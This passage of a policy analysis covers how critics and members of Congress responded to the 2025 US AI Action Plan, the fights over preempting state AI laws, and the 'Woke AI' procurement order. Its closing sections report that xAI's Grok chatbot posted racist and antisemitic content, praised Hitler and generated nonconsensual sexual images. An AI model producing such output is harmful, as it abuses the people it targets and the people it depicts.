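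Allen-Kyle also said that facial recognition leads to wrongful arrests of Black people at five times the rate for White people. *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*, an article by Yu and Wessler for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), counted 14 publicly known cases in the United States, most involving Black people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine by March 2026. Neither count gives a rate, which would require knowing how often police use the technology on people of each race.

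Her broader point has better support. Yu and Wessler cite multiple studies that found more false matches for people of color, women, the young and the elderly. They also explain that investigators can miss a false match because the software finds people who resemble the suspect, so a witness or detective who compares the photographs is likely to see a resemblance too. After such a comparison, Maryland police obtained arrest warrants for Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who had never been to Maryland. Security staff at an Oklahoma military base found the warrants during an identity check and detained her, and she spent six months in jail.

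### Workers and patients

Unions objected mainly to the plan's lack of worker protections. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025) noted that the plan covers retraining extensively but does not mention discrimination, pay or the other legal problems AI can cause at work. The unions wanted a say before employers replaced workers, which retraining does not give them.

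The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, was not on the coalition's launch list, but in an email to supporters it called the Action Plan a "massive giveaway to Big Tech" that would harm workers. In October 2025 it launched its own "Workers First Initiative on AI", a set of principles for employers and legislators. In April 2026, Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported that the federation's president, Liz Shuler, had called a race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous" at an event with Senator Bernie Sanders.

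Some unions sought AI protections through their contracts instead of waiting for the federal government to act. In March 2026 Trump proposed a new AI framework that asked Congress to overturn state AI rules and speed up data center permits. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reported that union leaders criticised both proposals, although the framework's section on protecting workers' names, images and likenesses could help them in negotiations.

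Cathy Kennedy, then president of National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union, said nurses supported AI that improved care but opposed using patients as "guinea pigs" for untested systems that mainly cut labor costs. She did not describe a case in which AI had harmed a patient. Responding to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, the union added in *NNU on Trump executive order seeking to ban state A.I. regulation* that patients often do not know when AI is influencing decisions about their care.

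The American Medical Association was more hopeful than the nurses. Its *AMA Point of View Statement on America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) said the association was "encouraged" by the plan and expected AI to improve health outcomes and reduce physicians' workload. It agreed with the White House that a lack of trust was slowing adoption in medicine, and it offered advice on making healthcare AI transparent. The nurses were not seeking more trust in AI, because they feared that hospitals would adopt it too readily.

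### Consumer protection

Ben Winters called the plan "deregulation at all costs" in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025). He objected to its revival of the moratorium through federal funding and to its review of past FTC cases. EPIC warned in *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) that the review would put business interests ahead of consumer protection if the FTC interpreted its instructions broadly.

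In *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* (2025), a statement for the September hearing, Public Citizen disputed the argument that regulation holds companies back. It noted that investors valued OpenAI at more than $500 billion and Anthropic at $183 billion while state AI laws were in force. These valuations are good evidence that existing laws had not stopped the leading companies from growing, but they don't address venture capitalists' complaint that different state rules burden startups most.

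In the same statement, Public Citizen asked Congress for safety tests, independent audits and parental controls for AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support. It cited a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried one, and a lawsuit that blamed an OpenAI chatbot for a 16-year-old's suicide. It wanted these protections to be a national minimum that states could exceed.

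### Data centers and electricity bills

Environmental groups objected most to faster permitting. KD Chavez of the Climate Justice Alliance said in a statement collected by Iyer that the plan "opens the floodgates" to technology and oil companies and weakens communities' rights to protect themselves. KeShaun Pearson of Memphis Community Against Pollution blamed data centers for accelerating environmental damage in historically oppressed communities. Residents often learn what a developer intends to build, and get a chance to object, through the environmental studies that the White House wanted agencies to skip. The White House saw the time these studies take as a threat to American leadership in AI.

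The critics' argument about electricity bills appealed to people well beyond the environmental movement. Utilities usually recover the cost of new power lines and plants from all their customers, so households may pay for equipment that a data center made necessary. A shortage of generating capacity also raises prices across a grid. Public Citizen wrote that PJM, which operates the country's largest grid, had warned of bills rising by more than 20% in some areas with heavy data center growth. Public Citizen asked Congress to require independent studies of the effects on the grid and to make data centers pay the costs they cause.

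At the hearing on 10 September 2025, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Michael Kratsios whether he knew how much data centers were expected to add to household bills over the next four years. Kratsios almost certainly gave the reply, "I am not familiar with that number, no." The printed transcript credits it to Senator Ted Budd, the chairman, but Markey had addressed Kratsios by name and went on to "inform" him of the answer.

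Markey put the figure at "as much as 25 percent" and added that data centers had already raised the average home's bill in Ohio by $15 a month. Kratsios replied that no administration had been more committed to expanding power generation and lowering energy costs, and said he did not know the study.

Markey did not name the analysis, and "as much as" suggests the top of a range rather than what a typical household should expect. His forecast runs to 2029, so changes in bills during 2026 could not have proved it right or wrong. Public Citizen's 20% figure applied only to some areas. Kratsios described the administration's intentions but did not estimate prices.

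They agreed that AI needs much more electricity but disagreed about where it should come from. Markey accused the administration of "killing" wind and solar projects, including an offshore wind farm that was 80 percent complete. Earlier in the hearing, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had said that wind and solar made up 94 percent of new generation in the previous four years. He called for gas, coal and nuclear power instead, and Kratsios agreed that the United States could not compete by relying on wind and solar. Data centers run around the clock, which is a good reason to want power plants that do the same. But if Moreno's number is right, obstructing wind and solar would hold back most of the new supply as demand rises, and replacement plants take years to build.

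By 2026 some critics wanted to stop building data centers altogether, which divided the labor movement. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, supported a moratorium on construction, but union leaders at the AFL-CIO's convention in June did not, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). The building trades saw well-paid work in these projects. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, said "we can build data centers responsibly". In July National Nurses United (2026) called for a statewide moratorium in North Carolina.

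### Critics who found something to like

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, signed the coalition's statement but then praised the White House for using the Action Plan to promote open models, support the evaluation of AI systems and give more attention to their security. Samir Jain, its vice president of policy, still called the plan a "missed opportunity" because it largely failed to address the ways AI could harm people.

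Nicholas Garcia, senior policy counsel at Public Knowledge, another signatory, said the real limits on AI innovation were access to training data, computing power and research talent, and that the White House offered too little on all three. He described the plan as split between "political posturing and serious science". The National Fair Housing Alliance (2025), a civil rights group not among the launch signatories, commended what the plan did for consumer protection and community development. That is hard to reconcile with the Consumer Federation's view that the plan disadvantaged consumers.

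Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards and was not on the list either, read the plan as "increasing oversight of AI systems" without imposing firm rules. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed the work on biosecurity, interpretability, evaluations and responding to AI incidents because it would help the government understand the most advanced models, but he worried about the pressure on state safeguards. Public Citizen accused the administration of "gutting oversight", but it was looking at whether anyone could hold a company responsible for harming a customer rather than at what officials would learn about powerful models.

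### The coalition since the launch

The coalition does not appear to have followed its statement with a joint bill or a detailed programme. Members have mostly worked under their own names. In January 2026 the Consumer Federation of America urged federal agencies and state attorneys general to act against xAI, which it said had created illegal sexual abuse material. AI Now Institute's *Policy Brief Archives* list testimony by its staff to a House subcommittee on workforce protections in June 2026 and to Philadelphia's city council.

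On 19 October 2026, AI Now and the media organisation More Perfect Union held a "People's AI Assembly" in New York, whose name resembled the coalition's. Their announcement, *Join the People's AI Assembly in New York City on October 19*, invited the public to attend. According to AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*, the crowd spilled onto the balconies to hear speakers including Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the writer Naomi Klein and Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden.

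In November, AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, told WIRED that real safety concerns should be kept separate from unsubstantiated claims about human extinction. AI Now has wanted regulation since before the Action Plan, and several AI companies now want it too. The companies' proposals are mostly about controlling future models, whereas the coalition formed over what AI was already doing in workplaces, hospitals and police departments.

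## Democrats in Congress and the disputes over state laws and political neutrality

Democrats in Congress responded to the Action Plan in different ways. On the day the White House published it, Senator Edward Markey urged six AI companies to fight the order on "woke" AI. The next day the New Democrat Coalition, a group of center-left House members, released a platform that shared the White House's emphasis on innovation. Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* (2025) described the platform as an alternative plan for regulation and competition, centered on middle-class workers. The coalition recognized that Democrats had lost valuable allies in Silicon Valley.

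Maria Cantwell, who had helped defeat the moratorium on state laws, thanked Michael Kratsios at the hearing on 10 September 2025 for including technical standards, AI education and a shared computing resource for researchers in the plan. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record, the committee had already approved bipartisan bills on all three, but they then stalled. Cantwell also supported exporting American AI and wanted the effort to grow into a "tech-NATO" of countries with common standards.

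Other Democrats liked the goals but doubted the administration would meet them. Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin asked how it could loosen Clean Water Act rules and still protect the Great Lakes from data centers that use millions of gallons a day. Kratsios promised clean water and public comment on any new rule. John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested a national law with risk assessments, disclosures to users and privacy protections for training data. Kratsios preferred separate rules for each use of AI, written by the agencies that already regulate medical devices or cars.

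House Democrats pressed Kratsios on more dangerous uses at a second hearing, on 14 January 2026. In Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, asks whether China could use Nvidia's H200 chip to design nuclear weapons or nerve agents. The administration had just issued a rule allowing H200 sales to China, capped at half the volume sold to American customers. Kratsios replies that China already has chips capable of such work. Foster answers that "more is better", and Kratsios does not say why additional chips would make no difference.

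George Whitesides of California asked Kratsios about AI systems that improve themselves. Kratsios favored funding research on the problem but said that regulating "hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good. By the end of the year, Anthropic's chief executive was asking Congress for a law on such systems.

### Cuts to science

In September, Baldwin objected mainly that the administration was "cutting the legs out from under our researchers" while promising leadership in AI. She said it had canceled more than $800 million in grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and $8.9 billion from the National Institutes of Health.

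In January, Democrats turned to cuts at NIST, the standards agency. Haley Stevens of Michigan said the fiscal year 2026 budget cut NIST's funding by $325 million and eliminated 500 laboratory jobs. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia said NIST had fired more than 400 people and that the NSF had lost over a third of its staff. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina said the administration had canceled a $285 million institute in her district that used AI to improve chip manufacturing, although the Action Plan calls for more use of AI in chip factories.

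Kratsios answered in writing that the administration had redirected research toward national priorities. Its 2026 budget proposal preserved funding for AI and quantum computing, and the tax and spending law of July 2025 gave the national laboratories $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI. He told Subramanyam that he was not familiar with the NIST firings, but that an agency should "field the team that can best execute" its mission. He also pointed to Tech Force, a program that brings technologists into government and had attracted interest from more than 35,000 people. He knew no details about the canceled institute.

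This fairly answers part of the objection. Much of the canceled medical research had little to do with AI, so Baldwin's larger figure overstates the direct loss to the field. The cuts at NIST are harder to defend given the plan's own goals. Kratsios had told the Senate that researchers did not yet fully understand how to evaluate AI models, and that solving this would be his "number one priority" for NIST. But the Democrats did not say how many of the lost employees worked on AI, so their figures don't measure how far the cuts had set that work back.

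### Who decides which state laws are too restrictive

The plan's condition on state funding depends on distinguishing "prudent" laws from "unduly restrictive" ones. In September, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked Kratsios who would decide which laws were which. Kratsios said the agencies that fund each program would. When Peters asked who in the agencies, Kratsios deferred to their secretaries.

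Peters asked whether Kratsios could promise that Michigan would not lose federal money over two specific laws, a new one that made it a crime to use AI for sexual exploitation and an earlier one against deepfakes in political campaigns. Kratsios replied that he had no control over agencies' budgets and that Peters should raise it with the relevant secretaries. This answer was consistent with the plan's advisory status, but it gave state legislators no way to tell which bills might cost their states federal money.

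Kratsios argued against state laws mainly on behalf of small companies. He said a patchwork of rules favors large technology companies with "armies of lawyers". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had made a similar complaint about conflicting state laws. Kratsios did not name a startup that had given up a product because of state laws.

Ted Cruz objected to what the laws required as well as to their number. He said Colorado made technology companies report AI users whose actions could have a "disparate impact", meaning worse outcomes for one group even without intent to discriminate. Kratsios agreed that this was a good example of why preemption was needed. A single national law with the same requirement would solve the small companies' problem but would not address Cruz's objection to the requirement itself.

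Democrats replied that states were acting because Congress had not. Matsui (2025), a House Democrat from California, warned in a letter of 26 November that blocking state laws without a federal alternative would deepen existing harms and erode public trust. Her examples included Republican-led Utah, which requires some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI and had recently added rules for mental health chatbots. Don Beyer of Virginia told Kratsios that a bipartisan House task force had produced about 80 legislative proposals and that Congress had passed one, the Take It Down Act. The act requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent. Marsha Blackburn, who had led the vote against the moratorium, had also said in September that states had stepped in to protect musicians and writers because Congress had "proven incapable" of doing so.

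Few of these Democrats wanted 50 permanent sets of rules. Zoe Lofgren of California said she was not there to defend every state AI law, and recalled that her state's congressional delegation had supported the governor's veto of legislation that went too far. Beyer agreed that states should not create "chaos" once a meaningful national law existed. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the January hearing, wanted Congress to decide first what the federal government would regulate and leave the rest to the states. He and Beyer therefore disagreed largely about what states could do until Congress passed a national law, a wait that had already lasted several years.

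### The December 2025 order

Republican lawmakers tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the effort. With no law from Congress, Trump issued an order on 11 December. It told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of their federal broadband money not used for building networks.

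Beyer called the order an attempt to "kill responsible safety reforms" in a statement published by ALXnow, *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order* (2025). More than two dozen House Democrats supported his GUARDRAILS Act, a bill defending states' right to make AI laws, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Some Republicans also objected to the order, including Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who said an executive order "can't preempt state legislative action".

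Lofgren argued in January that the order was unconstitutional because it let the administration decide which state laws were too burdensome and where billions of dollars should go. She said those decisions belonged to Congress and the state legislatures. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

The two parts of the order raise different legal problems. A president can tell the Justice Department task force to sue a state, but a judge decides whether the state's law stands. Withholding broadband money takes effect without a judge's approval, and whether it is lawful depends largely on whether Congress, when it created the program, let the administration add a condition about AI.

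Beyer asked Kratsios which part of the Constitution allowed the director of OSTP to overrule a state legislature. Kratsios said that the commerce secretary would identify the onerous laws in consultation with him, a decision he had left to each funding agency in September. He said the process was still "to be determined", and states still could not find out what standard their laws had to meet.

Kratsios also stressed the order's exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI. He described these exceptions as limits on the legislation that he and David Sacks were to propose to Congress. They do not stop the Justice Department from challenging a state law on one of those subjects in court.

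### Lawsuits and federal bills in 2026

The first major test was in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The administration got much of what it wanted, but it is unclear from the timing alone how much the lawsuits influenced the legislature.

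On 1 July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Colorado had already repealed the law the proposal singled out, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law.

When Peters asked about Michigan, Kratsios could not promise that a state would be safe from federal pressure over a law against AI sexual exploitation. Less than a year later, the administration opposed such a law in court. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department had filed in support of xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make nude images of people. In August, a federal judge was considering whether to block the law.

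The threat to funding is harder to assess. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year's disputes, published on 29 November, mentions no state that had lost broadband money.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The most important for the states was a June draft from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have preempted state AI laws for three years, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

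The two then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing the risks of their models;
- having outside auditors examine them;
- reporting incidents.

States could still protect children, set rules for businesses that use AI, apply their general laws to AI companies and decide what AI their own agencies buy. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would go further in the states' favor by letting any state law more protective than the federal one stay in force.

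In September a bipartisan coalition of 26 state attorneys general also urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). This request is consistent with attorneys general's opposition to preemption ten months earlier, since a federal minimum can add to state protections without replacing them. But someone would have to judge which law protects people more if, for instance, a state required faster incident reports but fewer audits than the federal law. Peters's question about who decides would then arise again in a new form, though this time Congress could write the answer into the law.

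### Markey's free speech argument

The December order also connected state laws to the dispute over political neutrality by directing the commerce secretary to identify laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". In January, Foushee asked Kratsios how the administration determined what was true, and whether the phrase covered systems that detect breast cancer as well as chatbots. In response to both questions, Kratsios referred her to the guidance that OMB, the budget office, had written for the Woke AI order.

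Markey (2025) attacked the Woke AI order on the day Trump signed it, in letters to the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. He argued that Republicans were mistaking factual answers for bias against conservatives. He cited studies finding that conservative social media users share more misinformation, which would explain why platforms penalise them more often. Those studies are about people's posts, so they do not establish whether chatbots lean left.

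Even if chatbots were biased, Markey wrote, the government could not use its power to make private companies adopt particular political views. Many of these companies hold federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars, and the order's definition of neutrality is vague, so they have a financial reason to avoid any answer that might upset the administration. Markey argued that the First Amendment forbids this kind of interference with private speech, and he urged the companies to resist.

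The administration argued that it was only setting requirements for its own purchases. Kratsios told senators that agencies should buy models that are "truth seeking and accurate". He also defended removing diversity and related subjects from NIST's risk guide, telling the House that "political rhetoric" devalued the agency's scientific work.

A government agency can reasonably reject a product that does its job badly, but the First Amendment problem is more serious if officials use a contract to change what a company's chatbot tells everyone else. Trump's order disclaims that aim by saying the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But Kratsios weakened this defense in September, when he called procurement a tool to "move the companies in a direction toward truth seeking and accurate models". He said the government had "a lot of leverage" because developers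 were eager for federal business, and spoke of the models available "to the American people". Markey had accused the administration of doing something close to this.

Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, offered the hearing's main evidence of left-wing bias. His staff had asked ChatGPT a series of questions, demanding yes-or-no answers to several. It answered yes when asked whether children should receive gender-affirming care and no when asked whether God is real. The answers suggest a leaning on some contested subjects, but a one-word answer cannot acknowledge uncertainty, which the Woke AI order sometimes requires models to do.

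### Grok as a test of the order

Democrats used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to test whether the administration would apply its standard to a company owned by a Trump ally. In May 2025, Grok had posted that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right". Markey asked Kratsios whether a model that said it was intentionally trained to adopt a political viewpoint would violate the order. "Yes, if the model wasn't true seeking or accurate," Kratsios replied. Markey then read him Grok's post and asked whether xAI should lose its federal contracts. Kratsios again said yes, but only for models that failed a standard OMB had not yet defined.

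The post that Markey treated as an admission is weak evidence, because a chatbot can confidently describe its own training without having any reliable record of it. Kratsios kept returning to accuracy and avoided saying whether political training alone would violate the order. The order requires neutrality as well as truthfulness, and a developer could train a model to favor one party while keeping its factual statements accurate.

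Peters and Jacky Rosen of Nevada raised Grok's racist and antisemitic posts. Rosen said xAI had answered none of the questions in a bipartisan letter she had led. She also cited a *Wired* report that the White House had pressed the government's purchasing agency to approve Grok. Kratsios agreed that the posts she described were not truth-seeking or accurate, but he did not commit to removing the chatbot.

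OMB issued its guidance late in 2025, and Kratsios told the House in January that agencies buying language models now had to follow it. Laura Friedman, a California Democrat, said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced days earlier that Grok would run on all of the Pentagon's networks, including classified ones. She read posts from July 2025 in which Grok had praised Hitler. Lofgren raised a newer scandal, in which Grok had generated thousands of nonconsensual sexual images, some of children, while the government was paying xAI for the chatbot.

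Kratsios said he had no role in buying Grok and that agencies should punish employees who misused it. That did not answer Lofgren's objection to the payments to xAI. xAI may have corrected the model or met the guidance in some other way, but Kratsios did not say so, and he gave no example of an agency rejecting a model under the new rules.

Friedman accepted that Musk had "every right" to build his ideology into his own chatbot, but objected to the government rewarding him for it with contracts. Her argument assumes, as Trump's order does, that agencies may consider a model's political slant when they choose what to buy. Markey, by contrast, thought the order unconstitutional, though he too told Kratsios that the administration had to apply it evenhandedly as long as it was in force.
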